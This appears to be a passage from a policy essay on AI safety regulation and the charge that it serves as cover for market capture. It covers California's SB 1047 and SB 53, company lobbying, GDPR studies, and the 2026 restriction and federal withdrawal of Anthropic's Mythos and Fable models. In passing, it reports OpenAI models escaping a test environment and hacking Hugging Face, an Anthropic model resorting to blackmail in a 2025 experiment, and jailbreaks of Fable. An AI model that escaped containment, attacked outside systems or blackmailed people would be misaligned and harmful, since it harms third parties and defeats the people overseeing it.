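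Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would not have needed a license or other official approval to release a model, but the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release.

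SB 53 drops most of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called its approach "very light-touch". Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and must summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. The bill sets no standard for the framework, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

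| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million for training | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require annual revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, tests before release | Published safety framework, risk summaries at release |
| Ban on release | If the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
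| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 reserved its percentage penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Even for the cheapest model it covered, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million, ten times the cap in SB 53.

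New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) resembles SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat ones, and required incident reports within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline.

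### The opponents of SB 1047

Most of the companies that could easily have afforded to comply with SB 1047 fought it. On August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because chemical and biological weapons are a matter of national security. It also warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Altman had proposed licensing in Washington the year before, so an accuser could argue that OpenAI wanted federal rules to protect it from competitors. But the three bills in Congress that OpenAI endorsed in the letter dealt with a federal safety institute, computing for researchers, and AI education, and none of them would have kept a rival out of the market.

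Google complained that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). (A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a similar remark to Meta.)

Meta objected more specifically to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Government Technology reports that it also objected to being responsible for how other people used its technology. SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model wouldn't enable a disaster, and Meta was giving its Llama models to anyone who wanted to modify them. Howard's argument about publishers therefore applied to Meta, one of the richest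 companies in the world. The final text kept the duty of care but limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, so Meta wouldn't have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), whose funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, argued instead that the bill would increase concentration, because startups would have to pay for outside counsel while large companies have "armies of lawyers". The Markup reports that the incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders warned that vague wording could "kill California tech". A coalition that included the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, predicted that the effects would "flow downstream" to startups, small businesses and researchers. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which publish or host open-source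 software and models, supported the goal of responsible development but feared the bill would harm the open-source community.

As predicted, small firms, or people who spoke for them, expected to bear the cost. The rest of the prediction mostly failed, because the large companies were on the same side as the startups.

Academics were split over the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Ng and LeCun were among its critics, according to Fortune (2024). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, called it "troubling" and thought it could concentrate AI in a few big companies. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* notes that the institute she co-directs gets money from technology companies, including Google and IBM.

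The bill's sponsors included Encode Justice, a youth organization, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, funded the center. Several former OpenAI employees also supported the bill. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the news organization CalMatters that OpenAI shouldn't "be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately". His criticism is hard to reconcile with the idea that he supported the bill for OpenAI's benefit. The moral advocates, whom Yandle calls Baptists, had little corporate support apart from Elon Musk, who endorsed the bill shortly before the final vote and whose company xAI would have had to comply with it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was an adviser to xAI.

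### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic's position is harder to classify. Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on July 23 that it would not support the bill as written. It wanted legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and let companies decide what their safety protocols contained. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic also asked for 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, and proposed letting the state raise the threshold for covered models "to further narrow the scope".

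A company trying to shut out smaller rivals would want the threshold to move the other way. Most of Anthropic's requests look more like an attempt to weaken the rules that would bind it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Anthropic's stated reason was that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, and a company that sincerely believed this might have made the same requests. Its request to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models looks more like an attempt to shut out smaller rivals, because uniform prices could have helped small developers that can't negotiate the discounts large customers get. Anthropic said the section had nothing to do with catastrophes, and the final bill doesn't contain it.

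The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments and rejected many others. On August 21, the same day OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill, Anthropic (2024) gave it late and lukewarm support, telling Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". Anthropic thought the bill would place a feasible burden on "companies like ours" and largely exempt smaller ones.

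Newsom's reason for the veto was almost the reverse of the pretext charge. He objected in his veto message (California Governor's Office, 2024) that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

### Who wanted small developers covered by SB 53

Critics who call safety advocacy a pretext could quote Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly committee reprinted. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, and would create "a level playing field". The law would therefore add little to Anthropic's costs while requiring other large developers with weaker safety programs to catch up. Anthropic's stated reason was that, without a law, competition might push companies to cut those programs. Both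 the commercial benefit and the safety reason could be real. Anthropic also praised the exemption for smaller companies.

The trade associations' position fits the charge more closely. CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another technology trade group, objected to the bill's focus on large developers and wanted it to cover every developer whose model posed a catastrophic risk. They cited DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model. The year before, CCIA had opposed SB 1047 partly because of how it would affect startups.

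That request could be evidence that big companies were trying to shift costs onto small ones, but the associations had a respectable argument for it. A group of experts that Newsom convened after the veto, led by Li and two others, gave the same reason in June 2025 when it advised against thresholds based on developer size. The request may also have been tactical, because a bill that covered startups would have been easier to defeat.

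OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz do not appear in the committee's lists of registered supporters and opponents, but OpenAI did write to the governor. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already met this proposed rule because it had a federal agreement, and it had announced the week before that it would sign the code. Any competitor could have signed too. Lehane also asked the state to exempt small developers from duties that larger companies were "in a better position to bear", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to overload small developers with paperwork.

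*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The result was close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. It created no new agency, left the content of the frameworks to the companies, allowed 15 days for incident reports and didn't extend whistleblower protections to contractors. But it lacked the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had offered in exchange. Even if Anthropic shaped the law, as Sacks alleged, the law was softer than the bill Newsom had vetoed.

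In one of the late changes, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, so a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, the law did not cover the incident. Wiener called that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

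### OpenAI changes sides

OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, and on August 21, 2026 it asked California for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their security throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

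Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat", because newer developers would have to pay for the staff, technology and review committees that OpenAI already has, but that the protections might still be necessary. Of all the company positions on the two bills, OpenAI's fits the moat hypothesis best, since a market leader that had already paid for costly safeguards was asking the state to require them of everyone else. But OpenAI also had a simpler reason to want to look responsible, because its models had broken into another company. And if legislators kept SB 53's revenue threshold, the new duties would fall on Google, Meta and Anthropic, not on startups.

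The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, and later backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, found OpenAI's account of its earlier support "a little funny" but welcomed its request to toughen the law. In September, Newsom instead ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

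OpenAI had both supported and opposed regulation before. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported, from documents Time obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, a category that carries some of the strictest duties under the EU's AI Act. In May 2023, about a week after asking the Senate for licensing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, and then took it back. Lobbying against strict EU rules fits the hype hypothesis better than the moat hypothesis. A company that sincerely preferred licensing frontier models to the EU's approach might also have done it, although in 2022 OpenAI was objecting to the act's strictness as much as its design.

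### What compliance would cost

Whatever the companies intended, a rule can still favor the largest of them. Some costs of compliance, such as writing a framework or hiring a lawyer, hardly depend on a company's size. If F is this fixed cost and R is annual revenue, the burden is

share of revenue = F / R

so it halves whenever revenue doubles. Suppose that complying with SB 53 costs $5 million a year, an invented figure.

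| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of compliance | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| Forty times larger | $20 billion | $5 million | 0.025% |
| Exempt startup | $20 million | $0 | 0% |
| The same startup, if its customers insist on full compliance | $20 million | $5 million | 25% |

The smallest covered company's cost, as a share of revenue, is forty times the giant's. That is a disadvantage, but a cost of 1% of revenue would seldom decide whether a company survives. If the true cost were $50 million, it would be 10% of the smallest company's revenue, and the disadvantage would be serious. If giants also have more models to test and more incidents to report, their costs would be higher and the gap would be narrower than the table shows.

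SB 1047 would have treated a well-funded startup worse than SB 53 does, because it had no revenue test. A company with $20 million in sales could have come under the whole bill by spending over $100 million of investors' money on one training run. Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill could reach startups, and wrote that several it funded had raised well over $100 million for training. Under SB 53 such a startup must publish a short report about its model, report critical incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights, but the committee describes the civil penalties as applying only to large developers.

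Critics reply that a threshold can change. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would reach it in about 20 months. The firm also objected that a state agency could rewrite the definitions from 2027. The firm wrote its letter before the last amendments. In the final bill, the agency could change the number of operations but not the $100 million minimum cost, which rose with inflation, so only the legislature could have extended the bill to cheaper models.

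SB 53 gives officials even less discretion. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to make them. Legislators could still lower the revenue threshold after a frightening accident at a small company. So far they have only raised it, but since the Hugging Face hack they have faced pressure to make the law stricter. Other governments may copy what they do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says California's choices in carrying out SB 53 have consequences across the United States and abroad.

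Customers might also demand compliance from companies that the law exempts. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers may prefer the one with a published safety framework, because the bank's lawyers will ask for it. The exempt startup then has to produce something similar or lose the contract (the last row of the table shows the worst case). Startups that build on a large developer's model can avoid much of this by pointing to that developer's framework, so the burden falls mainly on startups that train their own models and might have become competitors.

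### What Europe's privacy law did to small vendors

Some of the best evidence on this kind of side effect comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for tasks such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. Sites were more likely to keep the leading vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook.

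The 17% is a relative increase in an index that adds up the squares of firms' market shares. An index of 0.20, for example, would rise to 0.234, which does not mean that any company gained 17 percentage points of the market. The overall increase disappeared by the end of 2018, about seven months after the law took effect, but it lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

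Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and Kretschmer (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Vendors in general lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share. Even websites the GDPR didn't bind cut back on vendors. This supports the worry about exempt firms, because it shows a rule can change behavior well beyond the companies it covers.

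A third study gives less reason to expect such effects to fade. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Although vendors may win back customers they lost for seven months, later market-share figures won't include the apps that were never built.

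SB 53 should have a smaller effect than the GDPR did. The GDPR applied to businesses of almost every size, and it made websites answerable for some of what their vendors did with personal data, which gave them a reason to drop obscure vendors. It also restricted data sharing, which favored companies that collect plenty of their own data. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and it imposes none on a developer's customers. A law that required every model to pass expensive tests, or made customers liable for their supplier's model, would be much closer to the GDPR. Frontier AI also had few companies to begin with, so the losses would probably fall on the mid-sized developers just below the frontier companies.

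Like Peltzman's examples from drugs and banking, these studies support the claim that remedies can concentrate control, but not the claim about motive.

### Strict rules or weak ones

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* about how industry influences American policy and which results would count as regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. They worried less about the kind of capture alleged in the pretext charge, a strict regime designed to protect incumbents.

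The experts mentioned these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials deferring to prestigious companies | 7 |
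| Media capture: shaping press coverage | 7 |

The study reports the beliefs of only seventeen experts, and another seventeen might have worried about other things. It can't measure how often regulatory capture happens. Companies could also set the agenda in the way Sutton or Andreessen suspects, by using talk of extinction to crowd out other concerns. But the changes to SB 53 in its last weeks fit the experts' fear of weak rules better than the accusers' fear of strict ones.

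Campaign money went mostly in the same direction. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. The network opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on state races.

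On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Nine months before the November 2026 elections, the money known to be behind the two industry-backed efforts was more than nine times Anthropic's gift, although Public First was also raising money from other donors. Because it cost Anthropic money, the gift is stronger evidence than a speech that the company wanted regulation. It doesn't show why, since a company seeking protection from competitors might have made the same gift. But Brockman and Meta were paying to elect opponents of state AI laws, and if the pretext charge were right, they would have been funding the laws' supporters.

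## Restricted models in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the federal withdrawal order

In 2026, powerful AI ended up in a few hands without the safety laws that critics had expected to put it there. Anthropic restricted a model on its own initiative in April, and in June the federal government used export controls to cut off all of the company's customers from two newer models.

### Anthropic picks its customers

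On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and such abilities would soon spread. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to use Mythos first and fix the flaws it found.

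Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations. It promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

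One company was now deciding who could use a tool that it considered dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic named the launch partners but described the others only as building or maintaining critical software. A regional hospital had to hope that its suppliers had access. Howard had warned in 2023 that insiders would gain this kind of advantage if the public could not have the models themselves.

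Some details don't fit a plan to keep an advantage to itself, though. Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models, were both partners. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be better suited to run the work in the medium term. On June 9 it gave everyone access to Claude Fable 5, a version of the newer Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

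### Was the warning an advertisement?

Within days, people began accusing Anthropic of marketing through fear. On the April 10 All-In podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026), David Sacks said the company had a "proven pattern of using fear as a way to market their new products". He had made a similar accusation the previous October. His favorite example was a 2025 study in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. Sacks said the researchers had prompted the model more than 200 times to get that result. He added that a year later, open models were just as capable and nobody had seen one blackmail people in ordinary use.

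It is fair to check a warning against later events, but a blackmail experiment tests what a model might do under contrived pressure that few users recreate. The lack of real cases counts against a prediction that blackmail would become common, but much less against a claim only that it was possible.

Sacks did not extend the accusation to the Mythos warning, which he considered "more on the legitimate side" because a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding bugs and combining them into an attack. He approved of giving software companies early access, and he estimated that they had about six months before Chinese open models caught up. He said even of the general pattern, "I'm not saying it's not sincere."

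Another host, Chamath Palihapitiya, did dismiss it as "mostly theater". He recalled that in 2019, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company released GPT-2 in stages for fear that it would unleash spam and misinformation. By 2026 GPT-2 looked very weak. Ingram recounts in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, pointed to an older precedent. In 1995 people compared the release of SATAN, a program for testing network security, to mailing automatic rifles to strangers, but the disaster never came. Both precedents are good reasons to start out skeptical, but neither is evidence about whether Mythos had found serious flaws.

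Many of the people judging the warning had money at stake. Brad Gerstner, who praised Anthropic on the podcast, invests in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic relied on fear and on the belief that "a small group of elites should control AI". She was competing with Anthropic for business customers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said her description was wrong. Platformer's columnist took Mythos as proof that AI executives had been honest about the risks, and disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The developer Willison (2026), who had no such obvious stake, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

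Outsiders could also check part of the warning. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. It also described a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had already fixed both. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint that would let anyone confirm later that it had the details in April. A company could do all of this as advertising, but it would still need to have found real flaws.

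Anthropic put the total at thousands of serious flaws, and most outsiders had to take the company's word for it. Ingram also mentions the objection that people could have found many of the flaws by ordinary methods. He answers that such searches take so long that nobody thinks them worth the trouble, so many flaws stay hidden. If Mythos searches far faster, the work becomes worthwhile, perhaps for people other than the software's owner.

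Ingram reports that the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an emergency meeting of bankers, and that banks and regulators in Canada and Britain held similar meetings. The officials' and bankers' alarm adds little evidence if they were relying on Anthropic's description of the model. But Platformer reports that Trump officials also urged Wall Street banks to test Mythos internally, which would have given the banks their own evidence.

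Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would soon spread held up well. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, OpenAI said in August that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. It had paused some of its training for two weeks after other OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July. Four months earlier, OpenAI's revenue chief had accused Anthropic of trading on fear.

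Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales of its best model, which is modest evidence of sincerity because a company that only wanted attention would have been reluctant to do so. But Dresser said in her memo that Anthropic had failed to buy enough computing power, and if she was right, it might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone anyway. Scarcity can also make a product more desirable. Ingram concludes that Anthropic oversells its models and that Mythos may still be as dangerous as the company says, which seems about right. Claims 1 and 2 of the charge therefore have different answers here, since Anthropic probably benefited from the warning and the main part of the warning was true.

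### A voluntary framework, then a compulsory order

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Mythos announcement led to the order. Trump told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and gave the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

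Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework would let a developer ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before giving access to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized mandatory licensing.

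Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not sort its customers by nationality on short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the tip apparently came from Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic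 reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that nobody could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

In April Anthropic warned that one of its models was dangerous, and in June it had to explain that this use of another model was ordinary. The statements are compatible because the first was about an unrestricted model and the second was about a narrow gap in the other model's safeguards. But if the April warning was advertising, it also reached the federal government, an audience Anthropic would not have chosen.

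| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | Eleven partners and over 40 other organizations | Anthropic |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | Commerce Department, whose order Anthropic could meet only by a full shutdown |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | Selected US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure | Commerce Department |
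| June 26 | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners whose names OpenAI gave the government | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| July 1 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's customers again | Commerce Department, which lifted the controls on June 30 |

Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed off longer than Mythos 5 did for the selected organizations. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos.

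### The legal basis

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

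Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department can privately tell a company it needs a license, and that it had often used such letters to keep chips from particular customers in China.

The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told industry that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The directive also extended a rule about foreign military intelligence to every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

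The administration had itself given up a more suitable tool. The Harvard Law Review points out that a Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Officials said at the time that the rule would have stifled innovation.

### Approval without published criteria

The executive order made public who would judge a model and how early the government might get access. But the hacking tests and the threshold were classified, and officials did not publish the June 12 letter or a standard for choosing trusted partners. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear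 which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, according to The Information, it was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability might help attackers, and developers could train their models to score low on it. Those reasons don't justify secrecy about the procedure, the grounds for appeal or the choice of partners.

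OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Altman instead announced a limited preview, which he called "bad news" and OpenAI described as a short-term step. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The delay was only twelve days, but OpenAI had waited for official permission to release a model, as it would have to under a licensing system.

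Analysts with very different politics used the word "licensing". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result "de facto involuntary licensing", and the progressive Center for American Progress made much the same argument. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) thought it was worse than formal licensing, because a company can't dispute a decision that officially doesn't exist.

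Cato also inferred that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but the evidence for this is thinner. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. If so, it cooperated and lost its models anyway, so its case does not show other developers how to keep theirs. Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency at least included tests that a company could prepare for.

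### Who controlled the process

Anthropic, the company critics most often accuse of seeking regulation, was the first target of the government's new power. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not control the process. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic wanted, because a company can seek a government power that is later used against it. The government was also not friendly to Anthropic. In February the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was still fighting that in court. Carpenter and Moss would ask for deliberate action by the industry that shifts policy in its favor. Anthropic's warning did shift policy, but the result took its best products off the market for nineteen days.

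Anthropic's reaction is more informative about its motive. The law professor Rozenshtein noted that Amodei had called that same month for a government power to block dangerous models, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On the evening it lost its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. If it had wanted this power only to hurt its rivals, it would have had a reason to back away after seeing that officials could use such a power against Anthropic too. Its continued support therefore suggests another motive, but this isn't strong evidence, since Anthropic would have looked foolish abandoning a proposal it had just published.

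The episode is much better evidence for another of the critics' warnings, that governments will stretch a safety rationale. Officials used a rule about foreign military intelligence to cut off a legal technology company. The James Madison Institute had warned that an administration that vets models can block a developer's revenue and therefore extract concessions, eventually about what the models may output. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, imagined officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Neither organization showed that anything like this had happened, but with the criteria secret, an outsider would have no way to find out.

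This is closer to Verdon's and Thiel's fears than to Sacks's accusation, because it requires claim 3 but doesn't require claim 4 to be true of the people who gave the warning.

Sacks kept blaming Anthropic. In August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticized the company on the All-In podcast, Amodei defended its approach on X. According to Kahn, he wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favor smaller competitors. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing. Sacks answered that an AI regulator would create long approval queues for models, and that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute" while his own side thought it "too powerful to centralize". By then the administration Sacks had served had withdrawn two models and delayed a third without any new regulator.

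Baker, an investor, also said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's spokesperson called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't denied it himself. A secondhand report and an employee's denial hardly change the odds that Anthropic's safety advocacy is a pretext. A recording or an email of the remark could be real evidence of ambition, but it wouldn't by itself show a plan to gain dominance through safety rules.

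The order gave foreign governments a reason to want their own AI. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that Britain, partly because of the June restrictions, was assessing what it would lose if cut off from American models. The British government pointed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI.

### How safety advocates reacted

If safety advocates mainly wanted central control, most of them should have been pleased by the order. Some were, including Liron Shapira, who had criticized Sutton's dismissal of the danger in 2024. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, released four days later, he called the order a "clown show" done for bad motives and complained that it ignored China and the possibility of a treaty. He was still glad of it because it proved that a government could stop an AI model.

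Critics of AI safety can fairly quote this, since Shapira welcomed an arbitrary use of power because of the precedent it set. But he wanted to stop AI before people lose control of it, and he said in the same conversation that it was probably time for a new administration. He is a technology enthusiast with libertarian leanings who used Anthropic's models for his own programming. The precedent was also less useful to him than he suggested, because the government cut off access to two finished models but did not order Anthropic to stop training new ones. It did bar the company's foreign employees from both models for a time. A president could cite the same precedent to punish a company over its politics.

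Others who want government oversight of AI objected to the order. The AI policy publication Transformer called it the "worst version" of licensing because officials had acted after the release instead of before it, used no formal test or agreed threshold, and relied on a law made for another purpose. The government's quarrel with Anthropic also made it hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush the company. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS quotes from Politico. He partly blamed officials' earlier dismissiveness about the risks, which had led them to hire no experts and prepare no procedure, so they improvised.

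The Center for American Progress accepted that the government may need to act against a dangerous model and that the June action may have been legitimate. It wanted Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic requested a similar statutory process. These objectors all accepted that the government should have some power over AI models, but wanted a law to limit how officials could use it.

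An opponent of regulation could reasonably answer that the June order had a weak legal basis and lasted less than three weeks, while a power Congress writes into law would be harder to challenge and might last for decades. Much depends on whether courts would stop an improvised order in time. Another Just Security analysis had predicted that judges would immediately frustrate any AI permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department named a statute and a customer sued, but Lutnick ended the controls after talks with the company he had imposed them on.

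## The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI

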